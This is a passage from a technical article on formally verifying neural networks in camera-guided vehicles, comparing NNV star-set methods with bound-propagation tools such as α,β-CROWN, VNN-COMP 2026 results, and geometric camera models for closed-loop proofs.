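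Suppose that half of the braking network's 7,680 ReLUs are unstable for a grey frame in which every pixel can vary. The analysis starts with 1,024 variables and 2,048 inequalities. Each linear program has 3,072 variables and 8,192 inequalities in the second layer, and 4,864 variables and 13,568 inequalities at the output. The unstable neurons alone need two linear programs each, or 7,680 in total. At 0.01 seconds per program, which is optimistic for programs of this size, one pass through the network takes 77 seconds. A braking run has 238 steps, so a single cell of starting states would take about five hours.

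An experiment by Tumlin and colleagues shows how verification time depends on ε. They verified ResNet-8, a network with skip connections, on 25 images of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved all 25 cases at every ε, but its average time rose from 6.1 seconds at an ε of 1/255 to 34.9 seconds at 8/255. The number of pixels didn't change, so the likely reason is that a larger ε leaves more neurons unstable. A commercial tool from MathWorks, which used DeepPoly and so needed no linear programs, also proved every case and took between 10.3 and 10.4 seconds at each ε.

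### Surplus that grows with depth

The approximation can get looser even when the range of every neuron is exact. For example, a layer that receives one number x and outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always returns x, so a chain of such layers returns its input unchanged. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is that the output and input never differ by more than 1. The property holds because the real difference is always 0.

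NNV's triangles limit ReLU(x) to at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) to at least 0 or −x, whichever is larger. Subtracting the second limit from the first gives the highest output that the approximation allows:

- After one layer, the largest difference occurs at x = 0, where the output can be as high as 1/2.
- After two layers, the worst input is −1/3. The first layer can raise it to 0 and the second to 1/2, a difference of 0.83.
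- After three layers, the same input can reach 3/4, a difference of 1.08.

The approximate method therefore proves the property for one or two layers but returns "unknown" for three. The exact method proves it for any number of layers with only two sets, one for x ≥ 0 and one for x ≤ 0.

In this chain, every neuron's computed range stays correct. In most networks the ranges widen too, so the surplus grows even faster.

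### Why a huge network can be easier than a small one

In 2020, NNV could prove properties of VGG16, which has about 138 million parameters. OVAL21, a benchmark from the 2021 verification competition, uses far smaller convolutional networks that classify 32×32 colour pictures. Yet Tumlin and colleagues report that NNV3 proved none of its 30 properties. NNV3 disproved ten with counterexamples, returned "unknown" for 14 and ran out of time on six.

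These results are consistent because the difficulty of verifying a network doesn't depend mainly on its number of parameters. Parameters mainly affect the convolutional and fully connected layers, where each extra generator takes about as much computation as running the layer on one more image. About 124 million of VGG16's parameters are in its three fully connected layers, which are quick to analyse. ReLU and max pooling layers took nearly all the time in the 2020 measurements, even though they have no parameters.

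The input set matters much more. Its number of generators determines how much memory the analysis needs and how many ways the set can split. Its width determines how many neurons are unstable, which in turn affects the number of linear programs and the surplus. The bell pepper sets each had one generator and were extremely narrow. After VGG16's first layer, the centre and generator took only 51 megabytes. In OVAL21, by contrast, all 3,072 colour values can vary independently.

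When a camera-guided vehicle moves a little, thousands of pixels change, but they change together, so a camera surrogate can describe the change with a few inputs. However, the pixels do not change linearly as the vehicle moves, so the surrogate needs nonlinear steps, which the verification tool must also analyse.

### Solving fewer linear programs

The remedy that needs the least computation is zonotope pre-filtering, which Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023) describe in *NNV 2.0*. NNV uses a quick estimate from a zonotope around the star set to identify which neurons need linear programs. If each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, a neuron's range is its centre value plus or minus the sum of its generators' absolute values. With a centre value of 5 and generator values of 1, −2 and 0.5, the range is 1.5 to 8.5, so the neuron is stable.

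Pre-filtering doesn't make the final set any larger, because NNV still solves the linear programs for every neuron that might be unstable. This is an advantage over using zonotopes for the whole analysis, which VeriVITAL describes as very fast but very conservative. But the pre-filter's zonotope widens from layer to layer, so it may rule out few neurons in deep layers.

Relaxed star methods also skip some of the remaining linear programs. The user sets a relaxation factor, which runs from 0 (precise) to 1 (fast) according to VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*. For a skipped neuron, NNV draws the triangle from the estimated range. If the real range is −1 to 3 but the estimate is −2 to 4, the triangle's area grows from 1.5 to 4. At an input of 0, where the real output is 0, the largest allowed output rises from 0.75 to 1.33.

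NNV can choose at random which linear programs to solve, or it can prioritize neurons with large estimated ranges, bounds or triangles. These criteria can rank neurons differently. For example, a neuron between −0.1 and 10 has a wider range than one between −1 and 3, but its triangle has only a third of the area.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested the relaxed methods on 90 queries about the collision-avoidance networks, 45 for each of two properties. The exact method proved 84 and found the other six to be false.

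| Method | Proved, out of 90 | Time, property 3 | Time, property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84 | 522 s | 90 s |
| Approximate | 61 | 0.637 s | 0.649 s |
| 25% of linear programs skipped | 14 | 0.619 s | 0.642 s |
| 50% skipped | 3 | 0.571 s | 0.568 s |
| 75% skipped | 2 | 0.384 s | 0.357 s |
| All skipped | 0 | 0.028 s | 0.026 s |

Skipping a quarter of the linear programs lost more than three quarters of the proofs and saved at most 3% of the time. But in the NNV3 experiments, skipping half of them on 50 queries about networks from reinforcement learning cut the average time from 0.14 to 0.08 seconds and lost none of the 32 proofs. Relaxation seems to work when the approximate method is more precise than the proof requires, and one may have to try it to find out whether that is the case.

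### Storing only the numbers that matter

Most of the 3.9 terabytes calculated for VGG16 would store zeros. Its filters are 3×3, so after the first layer one colour value affects at most nine positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 of the 3.2 million outputs. The values that can be nonzero take about 0.7 gigabytes, plus the space needed to record their positions.

StarV uses this in a format called SparseImageStar. It flattens each generator image into a column of a sparse matrix, which stores only the nonzero entries and their positions. Flattening separates pixels that were neighbours in the image, so StarV shifts the indices to recalculate their positions, which lets it convolve the columns without rebuilding the images. The saving is largest in the early layers, where the images are biggest and each input pixel has affected only a small area. After a second 3×3 layer, one input value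 can affect 1,600 numbers.

Tran and colleagues first compared memory use on VGG16 with 20 uncertain pixels. SparseImageStar needed at most 38.91 megabytes, while NNV and StarV's dense version needed up to 0.59 gigabytes. They report an 18-fold reduction, but these figures give a ratio of about 15. The dense figure is close to the 0.54 gigabytes needed to store a centre and 20 generators after the first layer.

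In the next test, between 200 and 3,000 randomly chosen pixels could vary in a picture of corn. The computer had 126 gigabytes of memory, and the time limit was 12 hours. The table gives results for SparseImageStar's faster variant and for nnenum, another tool based on star sets. nnenum ran on a version of the network with max pooling rewritten as ReLUs.

| Uncertain pixels | Coefficients at the output | SparseImageStar | nnenum | NNV |
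|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 643 s | 744 s | out of memory |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089 s | 1,355 s | out of memory |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512 s | out of time | out of memory |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,709 s | out of memory | out of memory |

SparseImageStar proved all four cases, and its running time grew slightly more slowly than the number of pixels. But each pixel could change by only 0.001/255, a thousandth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so, as in the 2020 experiments, the sets contain no 8-bit image other than the original.

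With 3,000 uncertain pixels, StarV's analysis of VGG16 added only 1,871 coefficients, although the network has more than 13 million ReLUs. Almost all neurons were stable, so there were few linear programs and little surplus. Sparse storage solves the memory problem, but the experiment doesn't show whether StarV could prove anything if the pixels varied by a visible amount.

On small images, the sparse format can be slower than the dense one. For the large MNIST network in the hardest brightness setting, it took 1.18 seconds, compared with 0.78 for StarV's dense version and 5.45 for NNV. All three proved 99 of the 100 cases.

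### Building networks that are easier to verify

Another remedy is to change the network. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (2021) recommends using average pooling to shrink images, transposed convolution to enlarge them, and as few ReLU layers as possible. A transposed convolution spreads each pixel over a larger area with fixed weights. Average pooling and transposed convolution are both affine, so they cause no splits, linear programs or surplus. The paper reports that such networks can still be accurate.

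Training can also help, for example by penalizing neurons whose inputs stay close to zero, so that fewer of them are unstable during verification. Such penalties can reduce accuracy, and they require retraining the network, so they don't help someone who has to verify a network already in use.

### One answer per pixel

A proof about a classifier with ten classes needs nine comparisons. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or pavement, to every pixel. For a 224×224 image and 20 classes, a full proof needs 19 comparisons for each of 50,176 pixels, or 953,344. If each comparison is a linear program that takes 0.01 seconds, they take more than two and a half hours after the reachable set is complete.

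Segmentation also takes more memory than classification. A classifier's images shrink on the way to the output, which partly offsets the generators that unstable neurons add. A segmentation network enlarges the images again at the end, when the set has the most generators. With 5,000 generators, the output set takes about 40 megabytes for a classifier with 1,000 classes and about 40 gigabytes for the segmentation network above.

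One undecided pixel prevents a proof for the whole image. Researchers therefore often report the percentage of pixels whose class they could prove. This percentage is useful for comparing networks, but it is a poor measure of safety if the undecided pixels show a pedestrian.

Object detectors have a similar problem, because they output a position, a size and several scores for each of many candidate boxes. For the detector TinyYOLO, Tumlin and colleagues use NNV's probabilistic mode, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. The memory needed for the set still grows with the number of outputs, and checking each condition on the output requires solving a linear program.

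VeriVITAL's documentation warns that even relaxed methods may be unable to handle large networks for street scenes and suggests the probabilistic mode for these networks. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) also uses statistical guarantees for segmentation. However, traditional probabilistic methods tend to become overly conservative as the number of outputs grows, according to *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*.

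The taxiing and braking networks avoid this particular difficulty, because one outputs two numbers and the other only one.

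## What can NNV and other tools verify on image networks today?

NNV now handles many more kinds of network than it did in 2020, but other tools have overtaken it on images. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition whose organizers run all the tools on the same queries. The leading tools mostly bound a network's outputs directly, without building a reachable set.

### What each version of NNV added

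The first version of NNV handled fully connected and convolutional networks, with pooling and batch normalisation, and could connect a network to a plant. In version 2.0 (2023), Manzanas Lopez and colleagues added support for semantic segmentation, which required transposed convolution and max unpooling. Max unpooling returns each value to the position max pooling took it from. They also added support for recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, and for the competition's file formats.

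NNV3, released in September 2026, extends star sets to video with what Tumlin and colleagues call a VolumeStar. Its centre and generators are whole clips, arrays of height × width × channels × frames, and the constraints on the coefficients work as before. A 3D convolution slides its filter through time as well as across the picture, but it is still affine, so the result is exact. One generator can describe a change that spans several frames, such as the whole clip getting brighter.

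Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, a benchmark called ZoomIn-4f. NNV3 proved that the network's answer stays the same for seven of the clips, whether each pixel could change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255. It took 36 to 38 seconds per clip on average. NNV3 could not decide the other three because of over-approximation. Ten clips are a small sample, and the proofs are only open-loop.

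NNV3 can also treat the weights as uncertain, which matters when a vehicle's computer stores them in rounded form. For a fully connected digit classifier, Tumlin and colleagues let the weights of one layer vary by 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. NNV3 verified 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method verified 13. These proofs don't cover rounding in the calculations that use the weights.

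Results on still images are weaker. On OVAL21, neither NNV3 nor the commercial MathWorks tool proved any of the 30 properties. NNV3 found ten counterexamples, one more than the MathWorks tool, but took 33 seconds per property compared with 0.28 for the MathWorks tool.

NNV3 does not yet support attention layers, the main component of transformers, which many newer vision systems use. Attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the picture. If one number is 1 + α and the other is 2 − α, their product is 2 + α − α², and a star set can't include the α² term. NNV would have to enclose the product in a larger set, as it does for ReLU. VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists vision transformers, which contradicts the NNV3 paper. Tumlin and colleagues write that they have started work on transformers, so the list may include support that hasn't been released yet.

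They are also moving the tool to Python, because NNV requires a MATLAB licence and most people train networks in Python. The successor, n2v, works directly with the neural network library PyTorch. It offers star sets, zonotopes and simple boxes, and solves linear programs in batches. It searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input to bring the output closer to a violation. NNV's competition entry instead tries a fixed number of simulated inputs.

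### Bounding the output directly

α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool in the competition, uses linear bound propagation. It works backwards from the quantity in question. For a classifier this might be the margin M, the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one. If M is positive for every allowed image, the wrong class can never win.

M is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. The tool replaces each unstable neuron's output y by a straight line in its input x. To find a lower bound on M, it uses the sloping upper side of NNV's triangle where the weight is negative. Where the weight is positive, it uses a line below the ReLU:

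y ≥ a·x, with a slope a between 0 and 1

M is now bounded by a weighted sum of the inputs to that layer, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The tool repeats the replacement layer by layer until only pixels remain:

M ≥ w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n + k

If each pixel xᵢ can differ by at most ε from its original value x̄ᵢ, the right-hand side is never smaller than

w₁x̄₁ + … + w_n x̄_n + k − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|)

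If this number is positive, the property holds. The calculation consists of multiplications and additions and needs no linear program.

Every slope a between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, but some slopes give tighter bounds than others. In the earlier example of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, the lower lines are a₁x and −a₂x. Their sum, (a₁ − a₂)x, has a minimum of −|a₁ − a₂|. The slopes 1 and 0 therefore give a lower bound of −1, while two equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. DeepPoly chooses a slope of 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, whereas α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. (The α in its name refers to these slopes, not to the coefficients of a star set.) By linear programming duality, the best slopes give a bound as tight as that of a linear program over NNV's triangles, if both use the same ranges for the neurons.

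If the bound is still negative, the tool uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into one case with x ≥ 0 and one with x ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds usually improve. The tool drops a case as soon as its bound is positive and splits the others again. One split is enough to verify the chain of three layers that NNV's approximate method could not verify.

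The β in the name refers to the multiplier that brings these conditions into the bound. When x ≥ 0, M is at least M − βx for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on M − βx is also a lower bound on M. For example, suppose M = x, with x between −1 and 1. Without the condition, the lower bound on M is −1. With β = 1, M − βx is always 0, which gives the correct lower bound for x ≥ 0.

### Why this scales better than star sets

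Memory is one reason. The generators for all the pixels of a VGG16 input photograph would take 3.9 terabytes after the first layer. A backward pass for one bound stores only one weight per neuron in the current layer, which is about 13 megabytes for VGG16's first layer in 32-bit arithmetic. The tool may have to run many more passes to find the ranges of the hidden neurons, but it keeps only one number from each pass, so it can run as many at a time as fit in memory.

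These passes use the same operations as training a network, so they run well on graphics processors (GPUs). In NNV's competition entry, only the statistical mode uses a GPU, and the star-set methods run on the CPU.

Branch and bound can also stop early, whereas NNV's exact method splits a set at every unstable neuron, even if the neuron doesn't affect the property. If three splits along each branch are enough to prove the property, branch and bound needs only eight cases, however many neurons are unstable. In the worst case, its number of cases also grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

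Its developers keep finding ways to avoid splits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which removes the part of a case where the bound already proves the property and continues with the rest. The neurons have narrower ranges over this smaller region. The developers report that this more than halved the running time on some control problems.

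Star sets still have an advantage when one wants more than a yes-or-no answer, such as the complete set of unsafe inputs. Linear bound propagation bounds only the quantities one specifies.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the rules and results of the July 2026 competition, which had thirteen tools. A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organizers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

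Teams could choose between rented computers of equal cost. Ten of the tools, including NNV, ran on one with 32 virtual processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and a GPU with 24 gigabytes. The table shows the five best tools and two others that use star sets.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Disproved | Solved in total | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
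| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |

NNV had also come fifth in 2025, but among only seven tools. The totals understate its gap to α,β-CROWN because almost a third of the queries come from one benchmark of very small networks that classify sentences. On the other benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the queries and NNV solved 48%.

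Vibecheck, in second place, is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also develop nnenum, created it in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code. It runs bound propagation and branch and bound on a GPU, and also uses zonotopes, star sets and other methods. PyRAT relies on zonotopes and also uses branch and bound. NeuralSAT adapts a search method from programs that solve logic problems.

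A lack of penalties is reassuring but doesn't show that a tool is sound. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. They usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks help expose false proofs. One consists of logic problems with known answers, and the other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there. NNV solved none of the 60 SoundnessBench queries.

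Even counterexamples can be doubtful because computers round numbers. In earlier years, the organizers accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet the conditions exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers don't count the result as evidence against tools that claim a proof. In the long run, they want tools to output proofs that another program can check.

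### Results on image benchmarks

The next table gives the number of properties proved and disproved on ten image benchmarks. The last two come from a smaller extended track.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 / 33 | 125 / 33 | 93 / 12 | 0 / 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 / 38 | 139 / 39 | 80 / 10 | 0 / 35 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
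| YOLO | 72 | 66 / 0 | 64 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 / 0 | 111 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| cGAN | 21 | 8 / 12 | 8 / 12 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 6 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 | 53 / 1 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 39 | 11 / 28 | 11 / 28 | 11 / 28 | 0 / 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 6 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks classify small colour photographs and have at least 17 convolutional layers. The time limit is 100 seconds per query. NNV's entry also used the statistical mode, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results don't show which answers came from it. Many of the 93 properties it is credited with proving on these networks were probably verified only statistically, because NNV3, using star sets and up to 15 minutes per property, proved nothing about the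 much smaller OVAL21 networks.

NNV also missed most of the counterexamples on these two benchmarks, while n2v found nearly all that α,β-CROWN did. n2v's gradient search probably explains the difference. The Collins Aerospace benchmark, whose network has about 1.2 million inputs, also tested the search for counterexamples, since all six of its properties turned out to be false. A tool only has to run the network on the right image to disprove a property, so success on this benchmark is little evidence that the tool could prove anything about a network of that size.

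In 2020, NNV proved properties of VGG16 for very narrow input sets. The competition's 18 queries on this network let anything from one pixel to all 150,528 colour values vary. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, while NNV, n2v and nnenum proved none. Ladner and colleagues don't state how much the values vary, so the result doesn't show whether α,β-CROWN can handle visible changes to photographs this large.

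The YOLO benchmark uses an object detector that takes 52×52-pixel colour images and has a smaller network than the original YOLO. A property holds if at least one bounding box still identifies the right object with sufficient confidence after the image changes. As described, the property doesn't require the box to be in the right place. A driver-assistance system that estimates distance from the box would need a stronger guarantee.

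The vision transformers are also small. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each pixel can change by 1/255. The tool ACT returned "proved" for all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, had removed almost every case with a known counterexample, so a program that always returned "proved" would probably have received full marks. ACT's perfect score is also hard to trust because the tool received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

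No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic sign networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and the other nine remain open. These networks reduce many of their numbers to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, so a tiny change in a pixel can switch a number from one value to the other.

The α,β-CROWN team also designed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and YOLO benchmarks. This could favour its tool, although for the first two the team removed the queries that its basic method could prove easily. Tools by other teams also did well on all three.

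### Networks that generate their own images

Two of the benchmarks are closer to camera-guided vehicles. In both, the network to be verified begins with an image generator, so its inputs are a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

The cGAN benchmark, by Feiyang Cai and two colleagues, concerns a car behind an obstacle. A generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a 32×32 or 64×64 image. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance when all five inputs vary within small ranges. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 queries. NNV found 11 counterexamples but did not prove any of the queries.

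The input set needs little memory because five inputs give only five generators at the start. The difficulty lies in the networks, which have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Some contain attention layers. Even in the purely convolutional ones, the image generator adds many layers before the perception network, and each ReLU layer can enlarge the set.

LinearizeNN is about the taxiing aircraft. Its networks join an image generator to the small perception network and the controller, so they compute the steering command from the position p, the heading error θ and two numbers for variation in the image. The tools have to show that the command f(x) stays close to a linear formula for all inputs x in a small region:

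Ax + b + U_low ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U_high

Such a result is useful in a closed-loop proof because one can then replace the network in that region with the linear formula plus an error between U_low and U_high. This replacement is much easier to combine with the plant's equations than the network is.

Nine tools, including NNV, settled all 60 LinearizeNN queries, and n2v settled 54. The LinearizeNN networks have about 200,000 parameters, making them much smaller than the cGAN ones. NNV also settled all 39 queries of CCTSDB-YOLO, where only two input values vary, and 96 of 100 on MetaRoom, a benchmark about tiny camera movements. When few inputs vary and the network is of moderate size, star sets can still perform about as well as the leading tools.

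### What the best tool still cannot settle

The competition's time limits are short, but more time doesn't always help. To design a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, allowing 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. He had trained the networks with certified training, which makes them easier to verify. Only 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) timed out, but they took nearly 35 days of computing time.

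The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network with an ε of 2/255. It classified 85.37% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 60.28% to be both correct and robust. Another 14.33% timed out, so the true share of correct and robust images could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. With an ε of 8/255, few images timed out, but the networks were less accurate. They classified about 57% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved about 35% to be both correct and robust.

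Kaulen chose 60 of these queries for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33. NNV found three counterexamples but did not prove any of the properties.

### What NNV's closed-loop mode accepts

Every VNN-COMP query concerns one network or several joined together, and none covers a vehicle moving and its camera taking a new picture. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted in 2023 that α,β-CROWN did not support neural network control systems. NNV does, which is one reason to use it despite its lower scores.

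According to VeriVITAL's *Neural Network Control Systems*, the plant can be linear or nonlinear, in continuous or discrete time. It can also be a hybrid automaton, which switches between several sets of equations, like a car changing gear. The taxiing aircraft would fit the nonlinear, discrete-time type. The documentation's example controller is a small network of fully connected and ReLU layers.

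For plants in continuous time, NNV relies on CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. VeriVITAL's *Control Systems* describes this setup for adaptive cruise control, where a neural network controls a car that follows another car. The user sets the time between two commands and a shorter time step for the calculation. CORA approximates the equations of motion by a Taylor expansion and tracks the set of states as a zonotope. The user also chooses how many terms to keep and how complex the zonotope may become, which trades precision for speed.

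ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition for tools that do this kind of closed-loop analysis. In 2025, NNV and four other tools took part in its neural network category, which had 12 benchmarks. The category concentrates on feedforward networks used as feedback controllers, so its results reveal much less about perception than those of VNN-COMP.

NNV's connection between plant and controller can't represent a camera. NNV multiplies the state by an output matrix, which selects or combines quantities such as speed and distance, and passes the result to the controller. This multiplication can't produce an image, because pixels don't change in proportion to the distance from an obstacle. The user therefore has to supply a camera model. If the model is a network made of layers that NNV supports, the user can join it to the perception network and the controller, as in LinearizeNN.

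## Can the set of possible camera images be derived from geometry?

Because camera optics are simple, a program can calculate what every pixel shows from a complete model of the scene and the camera's position, as video games do many times a second. A closed-loop proof needs the same calculation for a whole range of positions at once. The pixel ranges that robustness proofs use cannot replace it, because moving a camera changes a picture very differently from varying each pixel within a range.

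### How a small movement changes the picture

The simplest camera model is the pinhole camera, in which all light passes through a single point. A point that lies X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears

u = f · X/Z

pixels from the middle of the picture. The focal length f, given here in pixels, sets the magnification.

Suppose the focal length f is 800 pixels and the point lies 2 m to the side, at a distance of 19.5 to 20.5 m. It appears 82.05 pixels from the middle of the image at 19.5 m and 78.05 pixels at 20.5 m, so one metre of uncertainty about the distance leaves a 4-pixel range for its position in the image.

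Suppose the point lies on the side edge of a dark car with a grey level of 30, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the road behind it has a level of 230. In every row that crosses this edge, four pixels change by 200 levels. Robustness benchmarks typically use an ε between 1/255 and 8/255, which lets each pixel change by 1 to 8 levels.

Raising ε to 200/255 would cover both pictures, but no useful network could have the property. Every pixel of the car could then rise from 30 to 230, so the set would also contain a picture of an empty road. This ε is also far too large for pixels in the middle of the car or on the open road, which hardly change when the camera moves. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that even a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so a pixel range wide enough to cover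 it would be useless.

At a distance of 20 m, an ordinary ε of 8/255 covers only 1 cm of movement. A real pixel averages the light over its area, so an edge with a contrast of 200 levels changes a pixel by 8 levels when it moves by 1/25 of a pixel. The point moves 4 pixels per metre at this distance, so 1/25 of a pixel corresponds to 1 cm. An ε of 1/255 covers little more than 1 mm. A car at 20 m/s travels 1 cm in half a millisecond and a full metre in one 0.05-second step of the braking example.

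MetaRoom, a benchmark from the 2026 competition, defines its input sets by camera movements instead of pixel changes. That is the right kind of set for a vehicle, but the ranges are reportedly as small as 0.01 mm. Over that range, the point in the example moves 0.00004 pixels, and the pixel on the car's edge changes by less than a hundredth of a grey level. Covering the metre that the car travels in one step would take 100,000 such ranges.

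### A runway camera written as a network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry built the camera model into the network. Their tool, NNLander-VeriF, deals with an aircraft approaching a runway. The scene consists of the runway's two sides, represented as parallel lines 3,000 m long and 40 m apart. The camera takes 16×16-pixel binary images, in which a pixel is 1 if either line passes through it.

A ReLU network can't represent the division by Z exactly, because it can only compute functions made of linear pieces. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by changing coordinates. They describe the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, instead of by distance, altitude and pitch. This moves the division from the camera model to the equations of motion, which another part of the method handles.

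The camera network then only has to find out which pixels the line crosses. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so for each side of each pixel the network calculates four numbers and compares their signs. For two numbers a and b, the expression

|a + b| − |a| − |b|

is 0 if the signs are equal and negative if they differ. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with hand-chosen weights can do this calculation. It takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway line, or 34,816 for both lines. The controller has only 256, so more than 99% of the ReLUs in the joined network belong to the camera.

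Strictly speaking, this network can't produce the same images as the pinhole camera, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it does. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, whereas a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1. When the signs of a and b differ, the expression above gives −2 times the smaller of |a| and |b|, which can be any negative number. ReLUs can turn this value into a steep ramp between 0 and 1 but not into a jump, so a strict proof would need a bound on the difference between the network's images and the camera's.

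For the closed-loop proof, they divided the space of picture coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cubes. From the centre of each cube, they calculated one 0.1-second step using the network's command. They assumed that commands elsewhere in the cube differ from the command at the centre by at most μ, and used a bound on how fast nearby trajectories drift apart to find every cube the aircraft could enter next. A solver searched the resulting map for unsafe routes of up to 20 steps. The largest μ they report for a safe map is 1.1. The verification tool PeregriNN then checked, cube by cube, whether the network's commands stay within μ of the command at the centre. These checks are robustness queries that vary the aircraft's position, so the pixels change as they would in flight.

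Building and searching the map took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds, depending on μ. PeregriNN took 76 seconds per cube on average, so all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the controller is safe, but they show times only for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500.

The property is not demanding. The aircraft flies straight towards the runway at 25 m/s, the network controls only its pitch, and the proof covers two seconds, or 50 m of flight. The unsafe region lies at a distance of 800 m and an altitude of 200 m, with a pitch of 1 radian (57°). A μ of 1.1 radians per second means the commands may vary by 63° per second within a cube without invalidating the proof. The controller is also a small fully connected network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for a convolutional one.

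### Regions where the picture stays the same

If a camera records only which pixel a point falls into, small movements often leave the picture unchanged. In the pinhole example, pixel 80 contains the point whenever

80 ≤ 1600/Z < 81

The camera produces the same picture at every distance from just over 19.75 m up to 20 m, a span of almost 25 cm. From 19.5 to 20.5 m, it produces only five different pictures, with the point in one of pixels 78 to 82.

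*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to three-dimensional scenes. A scene is a list of triangles with known corners and colours, the usual format in computer graphics. The program that draws the picture shifts each projected corner to the top left of its pixel before it fills in the triangle. If two camera positions put all corners into the same pixels, the two pictures are identical. Multiplying the condition above by Z turns it into linear inequalities, so the positions that share a picture form a polyhedron. (Triangles that are only partly in view need extra conditions.)

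Every point in such a region produces the same picture, so the network gives only one command. The program can run the network once, in the ordinary way, without computing reachable sets, star sets or bounds for it, so the network can have any size and any type of layer. The program then moves the whole region according to the command, checks whether the region's path touches a triangle, divides the new region into parts that each produce a single picture, and repeats.

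The number of regions can multiply at every step. A second version of the algorithm therefore groups regions that lead to the same command and moves their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The hull may include positions that the vehicle can't reach, so if the hull hits something, the program traces the collision back to check whether it can happen.

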